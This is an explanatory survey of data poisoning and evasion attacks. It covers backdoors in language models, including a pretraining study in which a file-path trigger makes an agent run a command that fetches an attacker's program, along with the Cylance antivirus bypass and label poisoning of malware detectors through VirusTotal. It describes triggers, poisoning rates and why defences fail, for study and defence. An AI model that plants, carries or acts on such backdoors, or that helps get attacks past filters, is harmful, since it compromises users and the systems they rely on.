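Suppose that x₁ is +1 or −1 in genuine inputs and always matches the correct label, while x₂ is always 0. Genuine inputs provide no information about the weight w₂, because it is always multiplied by zero. The attacker takes inputs with x₁ = −1, sets x₂ to 1 as the trigger, and mislabels them +1. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the classifier gets every genuine input right but labels the attacker's inputs +1, because −1 + 2 is positive. Another million genuine inputs would not change this.

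Manoj and Blum call a classifier's unused room its memorisation capacity. It is the largest number of separate sets of inputs that the available classifiers can label in any combination while still labelling genuine data correctly. If a linear classifier has d features but genuine data vary in only s dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s, which is 1 in the example above. When d is much larger than s, even a randomly chosen trigger will probably work, so the attacker does not need to know what the genuine data look like.

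"Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning" proves that if a permitted trigger can move inputs into parts of the input space that genuine data leave empty, a backdoor attack can succeed however many clean examples the learner has. If the classifier has no spare capacity for those triggers, no attack can meet the paper's definition of success. This happens, for example, with certain linear classifiers when genuine data fill the whole input space and leave no room for a trigger.

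The number of poisoned samples that guarantees success is of the order of

(V + ln(1/δ))/ε

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail and δ is the probability that the attack as a whole fails. V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. The number of clean examples does not appear in the expression, but V does, and V generally grows with the size of the network.

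The theorem therefore offers a reason why the amount of clean data might not matter, but it does not explain why model size made so little difference. The number of samples it gives is enough for an attack to succeed, but attacks may need far fewer. The random-label experiments suggest that V is at least in the tens of thousands even for a small image network, far above 250. The theorem also assumes two categories and a learner that makes as few training errors as possible, so it applies to language models only by analogy. The analogy seems reasonable, because even a vast collection of text leaves most possible phrases unused.

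### Clean examples that strengthen a backdoor

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small network on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the researchers added the patch to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified only 9.8% of them as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set, the figure rose to 60.5%.

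A small regression model explains how this could happen. Let a be the effect on the network's output of the image being a digit from 0 to 4, and b the effect of the patch. The poisoned images have both features, so they only require that a + b = 1. The network can satisfy this by classifying the digits 0 to 4 as sevens and mostly ignoring the patch. Correctly labelled images of those digits without the patch require a = 0, so b = 1.

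Clarke and colleagues found similar effects when fine-tuning language models, but only when the clean examples resembled the poisoned ones and there were enough poisoned examples. Pretraining always includes plenty of clean text for contrast. This may have helped Souly and colleagues' models connect the gibberish with the trigger instead of with ordinary text, though their experiments did not test this.

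### Learning more from each example

Larger language models tend to learn more from each example. This helps them learn rare facts, such as the history of a small town that only a few web pages describe, but it also makes it easier for them to learn a false rule from a few poisoned pages. Souly and colleagues suggest that learning more from each example may offset any dilution from the extra clean text that larger models receive.

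Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) test the effect of model size more clearly in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, because their models all trained on the same amount of text. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads and starts an attacker's program, and the trigger was a company name in a file path.

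The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent produced the harmful command at least once. The success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. These rates would be lower with a single attempt, but the sizes can still be usefully compared because all three models had the same poisoning rate and amount of clean text. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models retain rare associations better through later training.

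### General damage depends on the poisoning rate

For an attacker who wants to make a language model worse at everything, the poisoning rate matters again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse. They trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion weights at various poisoning rates, mostly higher than those in backdoor studies, and compared each one with a clean model that had the same design and training schedule. The poisoned sequences contained a trigger followed by gibberish or French text, but the researchers tested the models on clean text:

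Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model)/(perplexity of the clean model) − 1

A Δ of 0.02 means that poisoning raised the perplexity by 2%. Over the range they tested, the results roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ Cε^a

where ε now stands for the poisoning rate. The values of C and a changed with the size of the model and the stage of training, and a was generally not a whole number.

That was unexpected, because a smooth model should follow a square law, with a = 2. Suppose a model has a single weight θ, with a loss of θ²/2 on clean data and (θ − 1)²/2 on poisoned data. Training on the mixture minimises

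(1 − ε)θ²/2 + ε(θ − 1)²/2

The slope of this expression is θ − ε, so training settles at θ = ε. The weight moves in proportion to the poisoning rate, but the clean loss rises only from 0 to ε²/2, because a smooth curve is almost flat near its minimum. Halder and colleagues prove that the clean loss generally rises with the square of the poisoning rate in models with many weights too, if the loss is smooth enough and the clean model is at a proper minimum.

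In the one-weight example, a poisoning rate of 0.00016%, the rate for the largest model Souly and colleagues tested, would raise the clean loss by about one part in a trillion. Real models are more complex, but the calculation shows how a model can learn a planted behaviour with almost no general damage. When Souly and colleagues ran standard tests on a Pythia model with a backdoor, its scores were within one percentage point of the clean model's.

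To explain exponents other than 2, Halder and colleagues consider heavy-tailed data, in which a few extreme examples carry much of the information. In their model, the probability that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q), so a smaller q makes extreme examples more common. The learner limits each example's influence to a cutoff τ. Raising the cutoff preserves more useful information from rare examples but gives poisoned examples more influence. The best cutoff depends on the poisoning rate, which is why the exponent need not be a whole number.

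The result also depends on how many clean examples there are of each feature. If there are many, poison is diluted everywhere, and the damage at the best cutoff grows as ε^(2 − 2/q). If there are only a few, most features receive no poison at all, but a single poisoned example can outweigh the genuine ones where it lands. The damage then grows as ε^(q/(q + 2)). For q = 2, the three cases compare as follows:

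| Type of data | Exponent a | Effect of cutting the poisoning rate to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth model | 2 | Damage falls 100-fold |
| Heavy tails, many clean examples per feature | 1 | Damage falls 10-fold |
| Heavy tails, few clean examples per feature | 0.5 | Damage falls 3.2-fold |

With few clean examples per feature, general damage therefore follows the same logic as the attacks on small groups.

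This explanation is less certain for the power law in language models. Halder and colleagues argue that stopping training after a limited time acts like the cutoff, because some aspects of the data take very long to learn. Measurements on a model with 168 million weights fit the heavy-tailed assumption, but they say the link to real training rests on unproven assumptions. They also warn that the law may not hold at very small poisoning rates.

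### Complex behaviours, later training and curated data

Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, since the model only has to stop producing sensible text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result does not show 250 documents could make a leading model steal data, and notes that the largest model tested was much smaller than leading ones. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

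Hu and colleagues showed that a more complex backdoor is possible, but not that it takes equally few documents. Their 0.1% poisoning rate amounted to 100 million tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The attack still occasionally worked at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to Souly and colleagues' total. But it was much weaker at such low rates, and the researchers trained only one model for each low-rate setting. All their training sets were also the same size, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of the poisoning rate.

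A backdoor also has to survive post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant. Souly and colleagues imitated this stage with up to 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English, which reduced the success of the German backdoor in Pythia almost to zero. But these examples trained the model against the planted behaviour, and a real developer may not know what behaviour to train against. When Hu and colleagues post-trained their models on clean computer-use data that did not target the backdoor, the backdoor survived.

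In all these experiments, the researchers also assumed that the poisoned documents would enter the training set. Anthropic considers getting them in the harder part for an attacker, because developers select and filter their data, and an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker might alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used training collection.

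Filtering could work well against gibberish, which is easy to recognise. A filter that removed 60% of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, which was too few to work in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but the attacker could publish 625 so that 250 got through. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were much harder to spot because they stated the planted rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software repair.

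Language models are also becoming part of security products. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, a 2025 paper, demonstrates a poisoned model that misclassifies security alerts. Choosing the wrong verdict is a simple behaviour, so a model might learn it from few poisoned samples. A user would also be much less likely to notice a wrong verdict than a page of gibberish.

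## The antivirus product that trusted files resembling a video game

Many antivirus products rely partly on a classifier, trained on malicious and harmless files, to decide whether a program file is safe to run. In July 2019, Skylight Cyber, a small security firm in Sydney, reported that one of these products, CylancePROTECT, would accept most malware if somebody added text from a popular video game to the file.

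### From a file to a verdict

A learned malware detector first turns a file into measurable features, usually without running it. For Windows programs, researchers often use the EMBER feature set, which includes the file's size, the outside functions it calls, the names and randomness of its sections, how often each byte value occurs, and statistics about its readable text (Košťál and Jureček, 2026, *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*). None of these features directly shows whether the program steals passwords, so the detector has to infer that from features that tended to accompany malware in the training set.

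A model then combines the features into a score, and thresholds determine how the file is classified. Cylance's scores ran from −1,000 for the most malicious files to 1,000 for the most harmless. According to BlackBerry's product documentation page *Cylance score*, a file is "unsafe" at −600 or below, "abnormal" from −599 to −1, and safe from 0 upwards.

The right threshold depends on how many false alarms customers will tolerate. The original EMBER model, a collection of decision trees, caught about 93% of malware at a threshold that wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless files. At a looser threshold, it caught over 98% but wrongly flagged up to 1% of harmless files. A computer with 10,000 harmless program files could then have 100 false alarms instead of 10. Vendors therefore have a strong reason to correct false alarms on popular programs, which may help explain what went wrong at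 Cylance.

The older way to detect malware is to search for signatures, which are specific pieces of code or data from known malicious files. Most commercial antivirus products still rely on a database of signatures, according to *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025). But an exact signature for a whole file is useless if that file never appears again. Stewart (2017), in *Stuck Between a ROC and a Hard Place*, reported from Microsoft's data that 96% of malware was seen only once. A learned detector can still catch a new file if enough of the file's features resemble those of older malware.

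Cylance's detector could do this. In a test commissioned by Cylance, the testing company SE Labs (2018) tried a model built in May 2015 on malware that appeared later. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reports that the model detected variants of the Cerber ransomware and other programs that did not circulate until 2016 or later. When researchers at Skylight Cyber changed a single byte of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, Cylance still scored it −852, which they said put the product ahead of more than half of its competitors.

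### The effect of the game's text

The two researchers, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, added text from the game's main program file to malicious files without changing the malicious code. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reports that this changed the verdict for all ten of the leading malware samples of May 2019, as listed by the Center for Internet Security. The score for WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, went from −1,000 to 545, and the score for Mimikatz went from −799 to 998.

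They then tested 384 other malicious files from online collections. The success rates of 83% or 84% in news reports come from a first test, in which the average score rose from about −920 to 630. A stronger version of the same alteration raised the average to 750 and got 340 of the 384 files (88.54%) past the detector, which Skylight Cyber summarized as "close to 90%".

The researchers also ran altered files on virtual machines protected by the product to test whether it would detect the programs by their behavior, but it did not stop them.

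### How universal was it?

Skylight Cyber called its method a "universal bypass". BlackBerry, which had bought Cylance earlier that year, first suggested that the researchers might have misconfigured the product, in a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *Researchers Claim They Bypassed Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus*. By 21 July, three days after the disclosure, BlackBerry (2019) had confirmed the problem but said it was "not a universal bypass". It said that the technique defeated one anti-malware component "in certain circumstances", and that the product also had defences that monitored memory, scripts and connected devices.

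The two sides were partly talking about different things. Skylight Cyber meant that one simple addition worked on almost any malicious file, while BlackBerry was describing the whole product. "Universal" was still an exaggeration, since Cylance still detected 44 of the 384 files and the researchers had tested no other product. Ashkenazy said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the effect on other products would depend on how much weight they gave to the learned model. But BlackBerry's wording made a serious failure sound like a rare one. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which publishes warnings about software flaws, reported in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) that the company's own tests found a success rate of 50%, and noted that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

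BlackBerry issued a patch on 21 July, first for scoring in the cloud and then for the software on customers' computers. The company added tampering checks to the code that extracts features, changed the model to detect when some features became "proportionally overweight", and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the particular text that Skylight Cyber had used, but doubted that it would stop similar attacks. It wrote that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering", basing this judgment on successful attacks against similar neural networks in image recognition. It knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files made such attacks harder. It advised customers to add other layers of detection, and developers to keep using signatures and rules.

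Later evidence was mixed. BlackBerry's *bypass remediation independently validated* (2019) reports that SE Labs, at the company's request, altered malware using the researchers' technique and others, and that the updated enterprise product caught every variation. This result is encouraging, but a test can only cover the alterations the testers think of. On 7 September, Skylight Cyber wrote that its method still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the enterprise version.

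### Two possible causes

The game's text strongly affected the score, but nobody outside the company could examine the training set to find out why. Two explanations are plausible.

The model may have learned the association from its training examples. If the text occurred in many copies of the game and in no malware, it was a shortcut that perfectly predicted "harmless" in the training set. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, gave Vice a similar explanation, saying that the model learns the attributes of good files and that "it's entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that".

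Alternatively, Cylance's developers may have given the game special treatment to prevent false alarms. Skylight Cyber found that the product had a separate list of a few dozen exceptions, which could override the main model's verdict on files closely resembling certain programs, including the game. But the researchers did not think this list had let the malware through, because a malicious file would have had to match the game in thousands of features. They suspected that Cylance had added the game to the list after false alarms and then retrained the main model to classify it correctly, and that this retraining made the model more likely to classify files containing the game's text as safe.

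This history is a guess, and Skylight Cyber wrote that it could "only speculate" about why the list existed. Some later accounts sounded more certain. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, wrote that the product had "evidently" been trained to ignore the game, but gave false alarms only as a possible reason. CERT/CC mentioned unusual design choices made "to achieve a white-listing functionality", but gave no evidence about the training. In September 2019, Skylight Cyber added that text from other games worked just as well. This fits a general preference for games better than a preference for one game, although several games could have been on the list or contained some of the same text.

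The two explanations could also both be true, and a simple example shows how they lead to the same failure. Suppose a detector adds up points for each feature and calls a file malicious if the total is below zero. A game shares some features with malware, worth −5 points in total, so the detector flags it by mistake. Training on the correct label raises the points for the game's text until the total is positive. If the text ends up worth +6, the game scores +1 and is no longer flagged. But malware that scores −5 also reaches +1 if someone adds the text to it.

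The detector could have avoided this by counting the text only when the game's other features were present. Training did not require that, because no training file combined the text with malicious code.

Giving the game extra weight in training makes the imbalance worse. If developers count each of 20 copies of a game 500 times, those copies influence the model as much as 10,000 ordinary files. An exception for one exact file would be much safer than favouring everything that resembles the game, since adding the game's text to malware doesn't turn the malware into that file.

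### Evasion without any poisoned samples

The Cylance case was an evasion attack and involved no poisoned samples. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists it as an adversarial example at the deployment stage. The game's files were genuine and "harmless" was the right label for them, so Cylance had no false examples to remove.

The case is still relevant to poisoning because it shows that a commercial detector could give a small set of features enough weight to override strong evidence of malice. An attacker who could add harmless-looking files with chosen text to a training set might try to create such an association on purpose, making the text the trigger for a backdoor. But the case doesn't show how many files this would take, since the number of training files that contained the game's text is unknown. Vice reports that Cylance trained on about a billion files, but that total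 is little help in estimating how many were needed to give the text so much weight. The case also doesn't show that an outsider could have put files into Cylance's training set with labels of their choice.

### Detectors that cannot count harmless features

One remedy is to stop harmless features from making a file look safer. In a monotonic model, adding a feature can only make a file look more malicious or leave its score unchanged. Microsoft had added its first monotonic models to its antivirus service in late 2018, and cited the attack with the game's text as an example of what they prevent. Another example is malware with a valid digital signature, which ordinary models may treat as a sign of a trustworthy publisher.

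Monotonic models caught less malware overall than Microsoft's ordinary models, so the company ran them together. By Microsoft's count, one monotonic model protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else caught.

Detectors in current research still have this weakness. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested Android malware detectors on 224,965 apps from Google Play. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled ones, and measured its performance from July 2022 to December 2024. Their simulated attackers added up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious app. An attacker who knew the model got at least 95.7% of previously detected malware past all but one of the ordinary detectors, and 64.4% past that one. Even an attacker who chose additions blindly succeeded 62.3%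 of the time on average.

These attacks succeed because many detectors, including neural networks, begin by adding up learned values for all of a file's features, so enough harmless features can cancel the malicious ones. Herzog and colleagues replaced the sum with a maximum. Their network turns each feature into 200 numbers and keeps the largest value in each of the 200 positions, so an addition can never reduce what is already there. But some positions still counted in a file's favour, and the attacker could raise those. Only when the researchers also required every position to count towards "malicious" did the attack fail completely:

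| Detector | F1 without an attack | Detected malware that got past it under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network that adds up features | 37.5 | 100% |
| Same network, with no weight allowed to favour a file | 13.1 | 0% |
| New design with a maximum | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| New design, with every position counting towards "malicious" | 38.4 | 0% |

F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 100 is perfect. Protection lowered the new design's score by about 10 points, because harmless features carry useful information. If a malicious app differs from harmless ones only in what it lacks, a monotonic detector cannot flag it without flagging them too. The researchers calculated how each addition would change the features instead of building and running every altered app, so the success rates describe a stress test more than what criminals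 achieve in practice.

Commercial antivirus products may detect altered malware better than research models do. Košťál and Jureček automatically altered Windows malware that a 2018 EMBER model had detected. The model missed 98.4% of the altered files, but most of the ten leading antivirus products they selected resisted them well. The researchers did not check that every altered file still worked, and the products may not have run with the settings customers use.

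Herzog and colleagues point out that monotonic models can still be poisoned. If an attacker adds apps to the training data that contain a malicious feature but are labeled "harmless", training tends to give that feature less weight as evidence of malice. The detector may then miss real malware that contains it. The rule that additions cannot lower a score doesn't help, because the feature no longer raises the score enough.

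## Malware detectors trained on other antivirus engines' verdicts

Many developers of malware detectors take their training labels from existing antivirus products. Anyone can submit a file to those products and see the verdict, so an attacker who provokes a false verdict may be able to plant a false label in a security company's training set, even though outsiders can't normally write labels into it directly.

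### How a verdict becomes a label

VirusTotal, a service owned by Google, accepts files from the public, scans each one with more than 70 antivirus engines and reports how many flag it as malicious. It also stores the files, and some subscribers can download them along with the reports. Researchers and companies use these reports to label programs because they could never inspect hundreds of thousands by hand.

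Dataset builders turn a report into a label by setting a threshold. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice of treating a file as malicious if about ten or more engines flag it and as harmless if none or only a few do. (This is a different team from the Yang and colleagues who studied rare patterns in images.) The labels in EMBER, a collection used to train several detectors, came from VirusTotal.

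*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) notes that dataset builders typically take harmless Android apps from the Google Play store, which vets its apps, and malicious ones from VirusTotal. An attacker should therefore find it easier to get a harmless app into the malware examples than to get malware into the harmless ones.

A threshold works well against mistakes that engines make independently. If 70 engines each wrongly flag 2% of harmless files, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that ten or more flag a given harmless file is about 1.4 in a million. But if nine of the engines copy another engine, a single mistake by that engine produces ten detections, so the chance is at least 2%, nearly 15,000 times higher.

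### Vendors that copied one another

Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, tested whether its rivals copied its verdicts. It created ten harmless files and reported them to VirusTotal as malicious. Within a week and a half, other companies had declared all ten dangerous, with as many as 14 following Kaspersky's lead. A Kaspersky analyst presented the result to journalists in Moscow in January 2010, according to a 2015 Reuters report republished by iTnews as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*.

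Kaspersky's verdict and 14 copies of it would pass a threshold of ten, even though all 15 depend on one company's judgment. The test is imperfect evidence, because Kaspersky ran it to support a complaint about copycats and "as many as 14" is a maximum. Antivirus companies also licensed each other's engines, so some of the 14 may have licensed Kaspersky's. For a dataset builder, though, a licensed engine repeats mistakes just as a copied verdict does.

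Common ownership can have the same effect. When Yang and colleagues altered malware to get past 13 antivirus engines, their success rate was 99.12% against Avast and also against AVG, which have had the same owner since 2016. Counting their verdicts as independent would overstate the evidence.

### Allegations of sabotage

In the Reuters report, two anonymous former Kaspersky employees made the more serious claim that the company had secretly tried for more than ten years to make rival products flag harmless files. They said the campaign peaked between 2009 and 2013, that its targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast, and that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks. By their account, engineers altered common, harmless files to look infected and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal, hoping that rivals would also flag the originals.

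Kaspersky Lab denied this, calling the accusations "meritless and simply false" in a statement quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Kaspersky denies faking anti-virus info to thwart rivals* (2015). The company also said it had been a victim in November 2012, when an unknown party tricked it into misclassifying files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the Steam gaming platform. Krebs on Security (2015) cited the head of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, as saying that both companies had experimented with ways to expose vendors who blindly accepted shared verdicts. Such experiments are consistent with the 2010 test, but they don't establish that Kaspersky sabotaged anyone.

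Microsoft found better evidence that somebody was submitting altered files. In March 2013, many customers complained that its antivirus program had quarantined a piece of printer software. Dennis Batchelder, who led Microsoft's malware research, found that the software closely resembled a file the company had already ruled malicious. Someone had made that file by adding bad code to the printer software. Over the next few months, his team found thousands of good files that someone had altered to look bad.

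AVG's former technology chief described similar waves of bad samples, about four a year for roughly four years. Avast also found doctored network drivers. Nobody identified the culprits, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident.

The printer software is a real case of what Feldman calls coupling, because a verdict on one file spread to a similar one. It's less clear that anyone had poisoned a trained classifier. The system Batchelder described flagged files that resembled known malware, and it could have been a trained classifier or a loose kind of signature.

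### Ransomware that would not run

Researchers at the security company McAfee reported a case that appears in catalogues of attacks on machine learning. They noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that somebody had submitted many samples to a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time. The samples shared 74% to 98% of their code and all had the same compile time, the date and time the program was built. The researchers concluded that someone had generated the variants automatically from one original.

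Many of the variants would not run, but antivirus vendors still labelled them as members of the family. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023) classifies the incident as poisoning, credits the McAfee team and marks it as a case study from ATLAS, the research organisation MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

The submissions, similarities and vendors' labels are observations, but the effect on machine learning is an inference. Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, a copy of the catalogue's files, says the variants "poisoned the dataset" used to identify the family. Another version of the entry in the same copy lists the models themselves as poisoned, but gives its source as "None". Neither version names an affected model or reports a change in error rates.

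The variants could plausibly have done some harm. A model trained on hundreds of them might learn to recognise the family by the variants' shared compile time and give less weight to features of the working ransomware. But a developer who removed near-duplicates might have kept only a few. The uploader's purpose is unknown, and could have been to see which variants the engines detected.

### Five copies of one app

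Lan and colleagues tested the whole route in two parts. First, they altered 160 harmless Android apps so that antivirus engines would flag them as malware, and submitted them to VirusTotal. Engines flagged all 160, with an average of 13 of the 62 engines flagging each app. No engine flagged any of the 20,284 control apps, which had gone through the same processing without the misleading change. The altered apps would therefore usually be labeled malware if the threshold were ten detections, but not if it were 20.

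To avoid contaminating other people's data, they simulated the second part. They trained detectors on about 32,900 apps, half of them malicious, and chose TikTok as the target. They added between five (0.015% of the training set) and 1,000 slightly different versions of TikTok to the training data, all labelled as malware, and checked whether the detector then flagged the real app.

The result depended heavily on how many false alarms the detector could raise. The table shows how often each detector flagged TikTok over ten runs, with the alarm threshold set to flag either 1% or 0.1% of harmless apps:

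| Detector | 5 false copies, 1% false alarms | 5 false copies, 0.1% false alarms | 100 false copies, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Boosted decision trees | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Neural network | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| Random forest, features from sequences of function calls | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Random forest, features from the graph of function calls | 100% | 80% | 100% |

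A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote. Without poisoning, none of the detectors flagged TikTok in any run.

Vendors try hard to avoid false alarms, so the stricter setting is closer to what they would want. At that setting, five copies worked reliably only against the random forests. Even 1,000 copies failed against the linear classifier, probably because it could not raise TikTok's score that far without also raising the scores of other harmless apps. Similarly, the linear classifiers in Rose and colleagues' experiments had to shift their whole boundary to misclassify one group.

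Making the detectors worse overall took many more false labels. Lan and colleagues labeled 328 randomly chosen harmless apps, or 1% of the training set, as malware. At a 1% false alarm rate, the neural network's detection rate fell from 90.3% to 88.3%, and the boosted trees' rate fell from 96.5% to 96.0%. With 6,575 false labels (20%), the neural network caught 46.7% of the malware, while the boosted trees still caught 91.3%.

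### Altered malware labelled as harmless

The attack on TikTok makes a harmless program look malicious. Košťál and Jureček studied the opposite error, in which real malware enters the training set labeled as harmless. They added part of their collection of automatically altered Windows malware to the training data and kept the rest for testing.

The detector missed 26.1% of the altered test malware when no files had been added to its training data. It missed 92.8% when the researchers added altered files, all labelled "harmless", equal to 0.5% of the training data. That would be 500 files in a training set of 100,000.

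The detector's F1 score on ordinary test files stayed at 99.60 out of 100. With P for the share of alarms that are correct and R for the share of malware caught, the formula is

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

The ordinary test files contained none of the altered malware, so F1 could not measure the damage. The original training data contained none either. If automatic alteration leaves recognisable traces, every training example with those traces had the label "harmless", and the only evidence against that label came from the unaltered originals.

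The detector generally became better at catching altered malware when at least 90% of the added files were labeled correctly, but it became worse at every tested amount of added data when 20% or more of the labels were wrong.

This turning point seems early, because a group with 20% false labels should still get an 80% probability of being malicious. A strict alarm threshold may be one reason. Košťál and Jureček had counted a file as malicious only if the original EMBER model scored it at least 0.871, and a similar threshold here would miss a file that scored 0.8. On a second, more varied dataset, the detector still improved with 20% of the labels wrong, so the turning point differs between datasets.

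The researchers assigned the false labels themselves rather than getting them from antivirus engines. The first dataset covered only 17 malware families with many similar files, and the researchers acknowledge that the detector overfitted to these. The unpoisoned detector caught only 27.5% of the malware from the second dataset. The increase from 26.1% to 92.8% may therefore be larger than it would be in a detector trained on more varied malware. Results from the second dataset don't show whether this is so, because 72.9% of its altered malware got past the detector even before poisoning.

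### A hundred near-copies for each target

Yang and colleagues combined false verdicts from real antivirus engines with poisoned training. They ran 13 engines on their own computers to imitate VirusTotal, and labelled a file harmless only if all 13 agreed. Their dataset had 241,070 Windows files, about 168,700 of them for training.

The researchers chose 60 targets, half malware and half harmless, that both the engines and the unpoisoned detectors had classified correctly. For each target, they created up to 100 altered copies, each slightly different, that the engines misclassified. They added these copies to the training set, labeled with the engines' wrong verdicts. Then they retrained eight types of detector and tested them on the original targets.

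| Poisoned copies per target | Share of training set, one target | Share of training set, all 60 targets | Targets misclassified, average of eight detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 56.25% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.40% | 70.42% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 82.08% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.87% | 83.33% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.71% | 92.08% |

The 92.08% in the last row means the attack succeeded for 442 of the 480 target-detector pairs. The paper's summary gives a poisoning budget of 0.06% per target, but the attacks on all 60 targets ran together, so the training set contained about 6,000 poisoned files, and copies made for one target might have helped the attack on another.

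Tests with a single target suggest that this help was not essential. In separate attacks, Yang and colleagues targeted the WannaCry ransomware and a harmless program, the main scanner in Kaspersky's antivirus product. With 100 copies, all eight detectors misclassified the target in both attacks. With five copies, four detectors misclassified WannaCry and six misclassified the Kaspersky program.

Average F1 on the test set was 97.43 without poisoning and fell by at most 0.15 points in any poisoned setting. A drop this small would be expected even from a completely successful attack, because the test set had about 48,000 files and misclassifying all 60 targets would by itself lower F1 by only about 0.12 points.

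Six defences had limited success. The most effective one, which discards training files with suspicious loss values, reduced the attack's average success rate from 92.08% to 82.14%. (The paper's figures for the individual detectors average 82.9%.) This defence removed 5% of each class, or about 8,700 files, which is more than the attacker had added, so it must have discarded thousands of genuine files while missing enough poisoned ones for the attack to work. The poisoned copies were hard to identify because they looked much like ordinary programs to the detectors.

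In tests on VirusTotal itself, the attack made harmless files look malicious but did not make malware look harmless. The average number of detections for 30 altered harmless files rose from 0 to 25.9, more than enough for a malicious label. For 30 altered malware files, it fell from 52.4 to 29.4, still well above the usual threshold. An attacker could therefore probably use VirusTotal to damage the reputation of harmless software, as Lan and colleagues also found. Malware was labelled as harmless only in the simulation with 13 engines, although Yang and colleagues suggest that this might be possible on VirusTotal with more work.

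### Near-copies and rare malware families

A target file's near-copies matter so much because a detector may have little else to compare the file with. Lan and colleagues' training set had about 80 files from each of its 196 malware families. If a detector treated a whole family alike, adding five files falsely labeled "harmless" would leave the predicted probability of "malicious" at 80/85, or 94%, and the attacker would need to add 80 to lower it to 50%.

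But a detector that can distinguish a program from others in its family will judge a file mainly by its closest matches. If the training set contains one correctly labeled copy of the file and five mislabeled ones, the predicted probability of the correct label falls to 1/6, or 17%. The other programs in the family do little to raise it, just as thousands of other harmless apps did little to protect TikTok.

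Using many near-copies also helps the attack get past some defences. Lan and colleagues tried a filter that checks whether each training example's label matches those of its nearest neighbours. With 100 false copies of TikTok, the nearest neighbours of a poisoned sample were mostly other poisoned samples, so the labels matched. At the 1% false alarm rate, every detector still flagged the real app in at least 90% of runs. At the stricter rate, the filter stopped the attack on one of the random forests, but the share of malware that this detector caught fell from 63% to 15%.

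Rare families should be the easiest to poison. If a family has only ten known files, ten false labels match the correct ones in number, even when the detector treats the whole family alike. Ten files would be 0.006% of a training set the size of Yang and colleagues'. But if the family shares a lot of code with a common one, the common family's labels would help protect it.

None of the three studies tested this directly. Lan and colleagues' dataset had at least 100 files for every family, and the collection Košťál and Jureček used excluded families with fewer than 1,000. Excluding small families makes measurements more reliable, but it leaves out the cases where the risk should in theory be greatest.

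### From simulations to commercial products

The studies by Yang and colleagues and by Košťál and Jureček are preprints, while Lan and colleagues published theirs in a journal. All three teams put the poisoned samples straight into the training set. A real attacker has to wait for a developer to collect the files and hope they survive deduplication, later rescans and manual review. Lan and colleagues say they do not assume that antivirus companies retrain their main engines on files from VirusTotal.

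Large vendors can also check a label using private data and their own analysts. According to iTnews, they became less willing to accept a competitor's verdict after the false alarms of 2013. AVG's former technology chief said the bad samples stopped after AVG set up special filters. Detectors trained on public datasets, including many research models, are probably more exposed to bad labels than commercial ones, but it is hard to say how much more without knowing how vendors choose their training files.

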